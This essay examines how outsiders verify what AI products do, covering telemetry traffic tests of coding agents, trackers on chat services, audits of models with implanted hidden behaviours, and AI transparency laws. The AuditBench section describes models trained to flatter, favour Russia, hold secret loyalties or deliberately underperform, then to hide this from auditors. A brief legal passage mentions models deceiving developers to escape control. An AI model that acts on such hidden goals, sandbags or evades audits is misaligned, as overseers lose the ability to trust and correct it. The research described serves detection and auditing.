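Traffic capture shows what left the machine on a particular occasion. Suppose a tester is checking an invented coding agent, Quill, which has a switch labelled "Share data to improve Quill". She makes a project with two files, putting the marker HERON-4417 in menu.txt and OTTER-9052 in diary.txt. She routes all of the computer's traffic through her own proxy and asks Quill: "Summarise menu.txt. Do not open any other file." She runs the test once with the switch on and once with it off, reinstalling Quill in between, and searches both recordings for the markers.

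| Result | What it would prove |
|---|---|
| HERON appears in both recordings | Nothing suspicious, because Quill needed that file |
| OTTER appears only with the switch on | Quill sent more than the task required, and the switch stopped it in this test |
| OTTER appears in both recordings | The switch did not stop the file from leaving, though it may control what the company does with it |
| OTTER appears in neither recording | The tester found no sign of the file, which is weaker than proof that it stayed on the machine |

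If OTTER does appear, the tester should check where the text was sent. The model may have opened the diary despite her instruction, in which case the text would be part of its conversation with the server. If the text went to a separate storage address and the agent's log shows no attempt to open the file, the client must have collected it without the model.

Negative results need more care, because the client could have compressed or encrypted the file, or waited until the next day to send it. The tester can first send a marker herself to confirm that she would recognise it in the recording. She can also replace the diary with 50 megabytes of random data, which hardly compresses. If the whole computer then sends only two megabytes, the complete file did not leave during the test.

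Neither precaution helps if the company collects files from only some customers. Suppose a flag on Quill's server turned on uploads for one account in 20. A tester with a single account would miss them 19 times out of 20. She would need 59 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one.

### Comparing coding agents and chat services

*What data do coding agents send, and where to?* reports tests of this kind that the security firm Chaser Systems ran on seven coding agents between July and September 2025. A researcher gave each agent the same tasks on a small computer game. Where possible, he ran them with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its addresses blocked.

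Settings with similar names had very different effects. OpenAI's Codex contacted only one OpenAI address and sent little telemetry beyond a session number and a version number. Claude Code sent nearly a thousand telemetry requests by default, but had documented settings for turning them off. GitHub Copilot kept contacting telemetry addresses after the researcher switched telemetry off. Six of those requests contained only an identifier and version details, but requests to another address seemed unaffected by the setting. Cursor's "Privacy Mode" made no visible difference to its telemetry, and Cursor uploaded project files whether the mode was on or off.

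The agents evidently did not need the telemetry, since they all kept working when it was blocked. Google's Gemini CLI tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry data when blocked, probably because it kept retrying. The versions tested are now old, and Chaser Systems has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a firewall that can block such traffic. But it published its procedure in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

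Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, which compared five agents' documentation in July 2026, says that outsiders cannot verify what Cursor and Copilot do with code. That seems too pessimistic about what Copilot transmits, because Chaser Systems could read most of its traffic. The claim is fairer for Cursor, whose encoding left the researcher with unreadable characters.

Two studies of chat services found more serious disclosures, to companies that users might not have known were involved. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 services in May 2026. Half sent the titles of users' conversations to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. In 15 cases, the same company received both some of the conversation and the user's email address. AI Lawyer, a legal service, put the conversation's title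 and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and ByteDance.

Traffic capture could show where the titles went, but not how the trackers had obtained them. Bekos and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test in a modified browser that logs every action by every script on a page. Trackers routinely read a page's title. On a news site the title is a headline, but on a chat service it is often a summary of the user's question, and the trackers collected it in the same way. This looks more like carelessness than a plan to sell conversations, but an advertising company still received the summary.

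Bekos and colleagues accepted every consent request, so their results do not show how much a user could have prevented by refusing. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues compared consent choices in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found that some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies. Six of the nine websites they tested, and three of eight Android apps, gave outside companies conversation titles, prompts, web addresses or screenshots.

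Unlike a list of scandals, these studies also count the services that passed. Bekos and colleagues can therefore report that half of the services in their sample disclosed titles, while nobody knows what share of television makers or carmakers were hiding something. But the rate applies only to popular services and to one kind of disclosure that happens in the user's browser.

### What happens on the servers

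Outsiders can capture the traffic sent to a company's servers, but they can't see what happens to the data there. Chaser Systems found that changing Codex's setting for training on users' code made no difference to its traffic, as one would expect if the code had to be sent anyway. According to Arize's summary of Cursor's documentation, Cursor's optional indexing feature uploads code in pieces, calculates a numerical representation of each piece and then discards the text. An outsider could confirm that the code was uploaded, but not that the text was discarded.

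The same is true of "zero data retention", which many business customers now ask for. It is a promise about what the developer does with data after receiving it, and it does not reduce what the customer sends.

A tester could try to detect whether her code was used for training by planting an unusual sentence in it and checking months later whether a new model can complete that sentence. A correct completion would be strong evidence of training, but she would learn very little from a failure, because models rarely memorise text they have seen only once.

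Outsiders otherwise depend on people with access. Auditors can examine a company's records if the company or a regulator lets them. Lawyers can demand internal documents in a lawsuit, but they usually need some evidence to bring one. Employees may already know the answer, though Volkswagen employees kept the secret from regulators for nine years. Dyck and colleagues found that access to information and the prospect of a financial reward each made people significantly more likely to report corporate fraud.

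Routing between models is slightly easier to investigate, because outsiders can compare the answers that different accounts receive. They could do the same if they suspected a company of giving auditors a special model. But only the company's records would show which model answered and why.

### Behaviour trained into a model

A developer can also train a model to behave in a way that users don't know about. The behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, and no line of code describes it. To test whether auditors could detect it, researchers give a model a secret behaviour and have others look for it. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams found the behaviour. In another, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify which models were deliberately performing below their ability.

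*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of these test cases. The researchers made 56 versions of one of Meta's Llama models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flattered the user, for instance, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

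The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format. A related tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. One model had learned to give only praise to researchers from Anthropic, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting. With the related tool, this model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used that clue to identify the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

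The result depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. It succeeded with these models only 22.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

Newer methods do better but need more access. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours, then trained a single add-on to make each copy describe what it had learned. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58 per cent for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

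The add-on also picked up some sign of the models that the ten earlier methods had missed. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of their answers, compared with about 16 per cent of answers from models that were not underperforming on purpose. That difference would justify further investigation, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

Since then, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, blended pairs of trained models to create extra training examples, which raised the share of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, but their method also requires the model's training data. They found that the earlier add-on missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead.

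*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the highest success rates, 83 to 91 per cent, for a method that pushes a model's internal calculations towards honesty. The test covered only the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, which are the easier ones to audit.

Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI cannot use any of these newer methods, because the methods require access to the inside of the model. For most outsiders, the figure for ordinary chat is the most relevant, and even that probably overstates what they could detect, because the AuditBench agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a harder test, in which standard questioning techniques never exposed a model's secret loyalty to one politician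 unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured.

However, the AuditBench agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best, so an agent running on a current model might find more. It is also uncertain how well any of these results apply to commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour implanted by brief extra training may be easier to detect than one that developed gradually.

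### Has AI made inspection cheaper?

Some inspections already required few resources. Cereblab's needed little more than a computer and an ordinary account. The main burden in checking software is usually the time a skilled person spends reading it, and AI can now do much of that reading.

Paixão and colleagues used an AI model to classify 349,404 pieces of text from the agents' requests. A person spending five seconds on each would have needed about 485 hours, or twelve working weeks. The model agreed with human reviewers on 93.4 per cent of a sample. They also had an AI agent search the source code for the changes behind each new instruction, and people checked 798 of its answers and found 795 correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000 investigations to compare their tools, far more than human auditors could have managed.

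But AI investigators can also misinterpret evidence they already have. One AuditBench model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigating agent mistook the behaviour for flattery and gave the wrong answer. The agent never tried making the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have.

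Neither study tested whether AI can find a function that a company has deliberately hidden in a commercial product. A current model could probably undo scrambling as simple as Claude Code's. A company could respond by disguising the function better, or by moving it to its own servers, where outsiders could not get the code for an AI to read.

Inspectors may also have to rely on the companies they are inspecting. Paixão and colleagues used Google's Gemini to trace the changes in four coding agents, including one of Google's. They had people check a sample of Gemini's output, which is a sensible precaution when using a company's model to look for things that company has not disclosed.

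## Which honesty rules do the cases support?

Outsiders can rarely check what a developer does on its own servers, so users have to rely on its word. The cases suggest seven rules that would make that word more reliable, each a response to something a company actually did:

1. Tell users about unexpected behaviour where they will see it.
2. Make an opt-out stop the sending, not only the later use.
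3. Do not disguise code or signals against inspection.
4. Behave the same under test as in ordinary use.
5. List changes that matter to users in the release notes.
6. Remove everything on uninstall.
7. Do not threaten researchers who report a problem.

These rules leave companies free to collect data and restrict their products. Vizio still earns money from viewing records now that it asks for consent, and Anthropic still limits what Fable will do. Volkswagen is the clearest exception, because it could not have sold its diesels honestly.

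### Notices and opt-outs

Sears described its tracking around the 75th line of a licence, and Vizio called its tracking "Smart Interactivity". Either company could have disclosed it in a plain sentence on the screen. Companies object, with some reason, that people ignore such notices, as users of European websites do when they click whichever button dismisses the cookie banner. Showing fewer notices would help, and the FTC took this approach when it exempted expected collection from its order against Sears. Under this rule, a coding agent should tell a programmer before it uploads her whole repository, but not each time it sends a file she asked it to fix. Companies will be tempted to call all collection expected, but they could check by asking a few dozen customers what they think the program sends.

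The rule on opt-outs comes from Superfish and Grok Build. Opting out of Superfish stopped the advertisements but not the interception. A developer can fairly reply that no switch can stop a cloud agent from sending the files it needs for its task, though Grok Build's repository uploads went far beyond those files. When the data is necessary, an accurate label solves most of the problem. "Don't train on my code" is an honest name for a switch that limits only later use, while "Improve the model" left programmers unsure what the switch did. A company may also need some records for billing or to detect stolen accounts, and it can say that no switch covers them.

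### Disguises and tests

The cases support a rule that software shouldn't disguise what it does on a user's computer. XCP hid its files, Meta moved its cookie where browser tools didn't show it, and Claude Code put a marker in an apostrophe. Preventing abuse, Anthropic's reason for the marker, is the best justification for a disguise, but a company has other options. It can run a secret fraud check on its own servers, and it can announce that a check exists without explaining how to evade it.

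Anthropic did something like this in October 2026. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) outlines new methods and estimates from early evidence that they have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The estimate dates from before the announcement, so it does not show how well the methods work against someone who has read about them. But Anthropic evidently thought describing them was an acceptable risk.

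Companies also scramble their programs to protect trade secrets from competitors. This hinders inspectors, but it is ordinary, and a rule against it would be hard to defend. The rule should cover disguising one thing as another, as XCP's makers did when they registered a program as the "Plug and Play Device Manager".

A signal can be invisible without being a disguise. Since 2 December 2026, European law has required makers of AI systems that were already on the market that August to mark generated text, sound and pictures so that software can recognise them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives this deadline. Readers may never notice the mark, but anyone can find out that it should be there.

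The Volkswagen case supports a rule that a developer must test the version it sells and report every difference it knows about, including how often the model seemed to recognise a test. The rule can't require more, because a safety evaluator may need a version without safeguards to see the worst the model could do, and because a developer can't promise identical behaviour from a model that has learned to notice tests. Anthropic met this standard when it published how often safeguards had interrupted Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. Meta's small print about Maverick did not meet it, because few readers of the ranking would have seen it.

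### Updates, removal and researchers

Apple did not mention in its release notes that an update slowed some iPhones, and Anthropic did not mention in its notes that it had added the Claude Code marker or that it later removed it. A company can list every change to what its product reads, sends or withholds while leaving out most other changes. That would answer engineers who might object that Claude Code has had nearly one release a day and that hardly anyone would read a complete list. Anthropic could have disclosed the marker's removal in one short line, such as "Removed a check that marked requests sent through some third-party gateways." Release notes should also cover changes made through server-side flags, since these let a company alter a program without issuing a release.

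Security fixes are harder, because attackers can use a description of the flaw to target computers that don't have the update yet. A company can reasonably wait to give details until most customers have installed the fix.

Uninstalling Zoom left its web server on the computer, and uninstalling Superfish left its root certificate. Companies have good reasons to leave some files behind. Saved settings help a returning customer, and a record of her expired free trial stops her from starting another. These files do nothing on their own, but Zoom's server could reinstall the program, and Superfish's certificate let an attacker impersonate a bank. An uninstaller should remove anything that runs, accepts connections or changes what the computer trusts, and it should offer to keep the settings. With an agent such as Muse, which works from a cloud computer, deleting the app should also end its access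 to the user's mail and payment accounts.

Carrier IQ threatened Trevor Eckhart with a copyright claim after he published his analysis. False accusations can damage a company, and Eckhart had made mistakes, but Dan Rosenberg's technical analysis corrected them far better than the lawyers' letter, which never specified what was false. If a fault is dangerous, the company can ask the researcher for time to fix it. Jonathan Leitschuh gave Zoom more than three months before he published.

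Since 2022, American prosecutors have been under instructions not to charge people under the main federal computer-crime law for testing security in good faith. A company can still sue a researcher or close her account. The threat of closing her account is especially effective in AI, because without one she cannot test a model that runs on the company's servers.

### California and New York

California's law for developers of the most advanced AI models has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act is now very close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency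 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments in March to align the two, but the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It forbids "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how the developer manages that risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. A developer would break this law by lying about its model's ability to help make such a weapon, but almost certainly not by lying about uploading people's code.

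The law comes closest to the Volkswagen case. If a developer knows that its model behaves safely only under test, but publishes the test results as proof that the catastrophic risk is low, that statement could be misleading under the law, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The legislature added this exception late. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

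In the discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one objection to the ban is that it encourages companies to say less about catastrophic risk, since they can't make a false statement if they say nothing. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less of a problem for the large developers' formal documents, because SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

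Those documents must also include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model, which arguably covers a safeguard like the hidden one in Fable 5. But a developer complies if the information is anywhere in its system card, and Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of one. Sears, which disclosed the extent of its tracking only deep in a license agreement, could have met a similar rule.

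Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* will give them 72 hours. Both laws count it as an incident when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls, if this materially raises the catastrophic risk, but neither has an equivalent category for a developer that deceives its users. New York could go somewhat further, because its financial regulator may consider additional reporting requirements. The New York law allows penalties of up to $3 million for violations after the first, though only the attorney general can sue for them.

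All of this may change if Congress passes a draft federal bill that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Who can safely report a concealment?

For nine years Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their superiors but not with regulators, so protecting employees who raise concerns may matter more than any duty to publish. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

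But this protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the protection. An engineer who worked on Claude Code's marker would probably not qualify, and the marker posed no catastrophic danger anyway. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be illegal, but it is much less useful for conduct that is merely dishonest. SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, although a former employee told the press about Cambridge Analytica. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

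The European Union protects more of the relevant people. Its whistleblower directive covers workers who report breaches of privacy law, consumer law and, since August 2026, the AI Act. An engineer in Dublin who reported an undisclosed upload to the data protection authority would therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who reported the same upload under SB 53.

### European rules and general consumer law

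The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports a delay until December 2027 in the rules for many systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring. But according to the National Law Review, the duties on general-purpose models were not delayed. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes that the EU's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement on 2 August.

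Most of these duties concern documents for regulators and for businesses that build on a model. The developer must give such businesses enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, so it would probably have to tell them about a safeguard that secretly weakened some answers. It must also tell the AI Office the truth, which is the nearest thing in AI law to the rule against defeat devices. A developer that gave the office misleading information, or a specially prepared model presented as the one it sells, would risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

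A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code's transparency chapter covers model documentation and would not have required xAI to tell programmers about the uploads.

Older, more general laws cover more of what the software itself does. Under the European rule on devices, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would have struggled to show that the marker and the repository uploads were strictly necessary, and neither company had asked for consent. American consumer law could apply to a switch that does less than its name suggests.

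The table gives a rough judgement of which laws would reach each concealment. No court has decided any of the AI cases in it.

| Concealment | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | European device rule | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's marker | No | No | Probably | Possibly |
| Grok Build's uploads | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Only a disclosure in the system card | Probably, for businesses building on the model | No | Possibly |
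| A special model for safety auditors | Yes, if it hid a catastrophic risk | Yes, if it misled the AI Office | No | Possibly |
| A program left behind after uninstalling | No | No | Probably | Yes, if it weakened security as Zoom's did |
| A legal threat against a researcher | No | No | No | Seldom |

The newest laws are therefore the least useful against the concealments that researchers have found in AI products. This is not necessarily a mistake, because lawmakers were worried about weapons and loss of control, which are much greater dangers than an unwanted upload. But a programmer whose code is uploaded against her wishes has to rely on laws that predate the agent she uses.

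California is also testing the limits of a state's power over AI developers. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced on 15 November that the attorney general had sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the formal investigation that preceded the suit, into an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It adds that the state is monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with its laws. The case concerns safety rather than hidden product functions, but a ruling on what counts as misleading the public could affect both.

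### Company promises and transparency scores

After the protests over Fable 5, Anthropic told users that they should be able to see its safeguards. Its documentation already listed what Claude Code sends. SpaceXAI promised to delete the code it had collected. Such promises can be valuable, but a company can usually withdraw them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments about pausing development. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Google published its Gemini 2.5 documentation so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

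SB 53 makes some promises harder to abandon. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. California does not require release notes for changes to the developer's software. A developer that wanted users to trust its promises could put the seven rules in its terms of service, where breaking them might count as deception under ordinary consumer law.

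The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published the most recent independent scores. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including how much they share with the public. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

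The index appeared in July, about a week after programmers learned of Claude Code's marker and shortly before cereblab's findings about Grok Build. xAI's low grade fits those findings, but Anthropic's top grade is hard to square with the marker. Two cases prove little either way, but such an index can't be expected to predict concealment, because reviewers can only grade what companies publish or what others have already found.

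*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a narrower index that measures only transparency, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly scored companies. Developers that signed the EU's code scored above average, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

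Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the other nine. With a group that small, one very open company can raise the average a lot. But the pattern makes sense, since a business customer, unlike a person installing a free app, can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, much as New York City's schools could insist on changes from Zoom.

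### Should developers be as honest as their models?

In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude that it should almost never deceive anyone, and counts technically true but misleading statements as deception. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the marker, complained that Anthropic had broken the transparency principles it promotes. Fable 5's hidden safeguard is open to the same complaint.

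A practical argument for holding both to one standard is that an honest model can make a product's deception more convincing, because the user has learned to believe the model. Suppose a programmer in June 2026 had asked Claude whether Claude Code was hiding any signals in her requests. Claude would probably have said no, without intending to deceive her.

The opposing view is that a company has reasons for secrecy that its model doesn't. Competitors would copy its training methods, criminals would study its defences, and it must protect its employees' privacy. Nobody expects a carmaker to publish the plans for next year's engine, and developers would be reckless to publish some of what they know about biological weapons. On this view, Claude can be so open partly because the company keeps its important secrets elsewhere.

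Separating secrecy from deception resolves most of the disagreement, and the constitution already does this for Claude. Claude may decline to say which company's AI a product runs on, but it may not pretend to be a different one. A developer following the same standard could refuse to explain how it detects resellers, but it could not hide the result of that detection in punctuation. It could also refuse to help with some research, but not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Similarly, SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from a safety document, but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

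The hard cases are those where a company hides that something exists at all. Keeping an unreleased model secret is easy to excuse, because nobody uses it or makes decisions that depend on it yet. Hiding a fraud check inside a customer's software is harder to excuse. Announcing the check will help some of the people it is meant to catch, which may cost the company money. But the check runs on the customer's computer, with permissions she granted for another purpose, and she can't decide whether to accept it if she doesn't know it is there.
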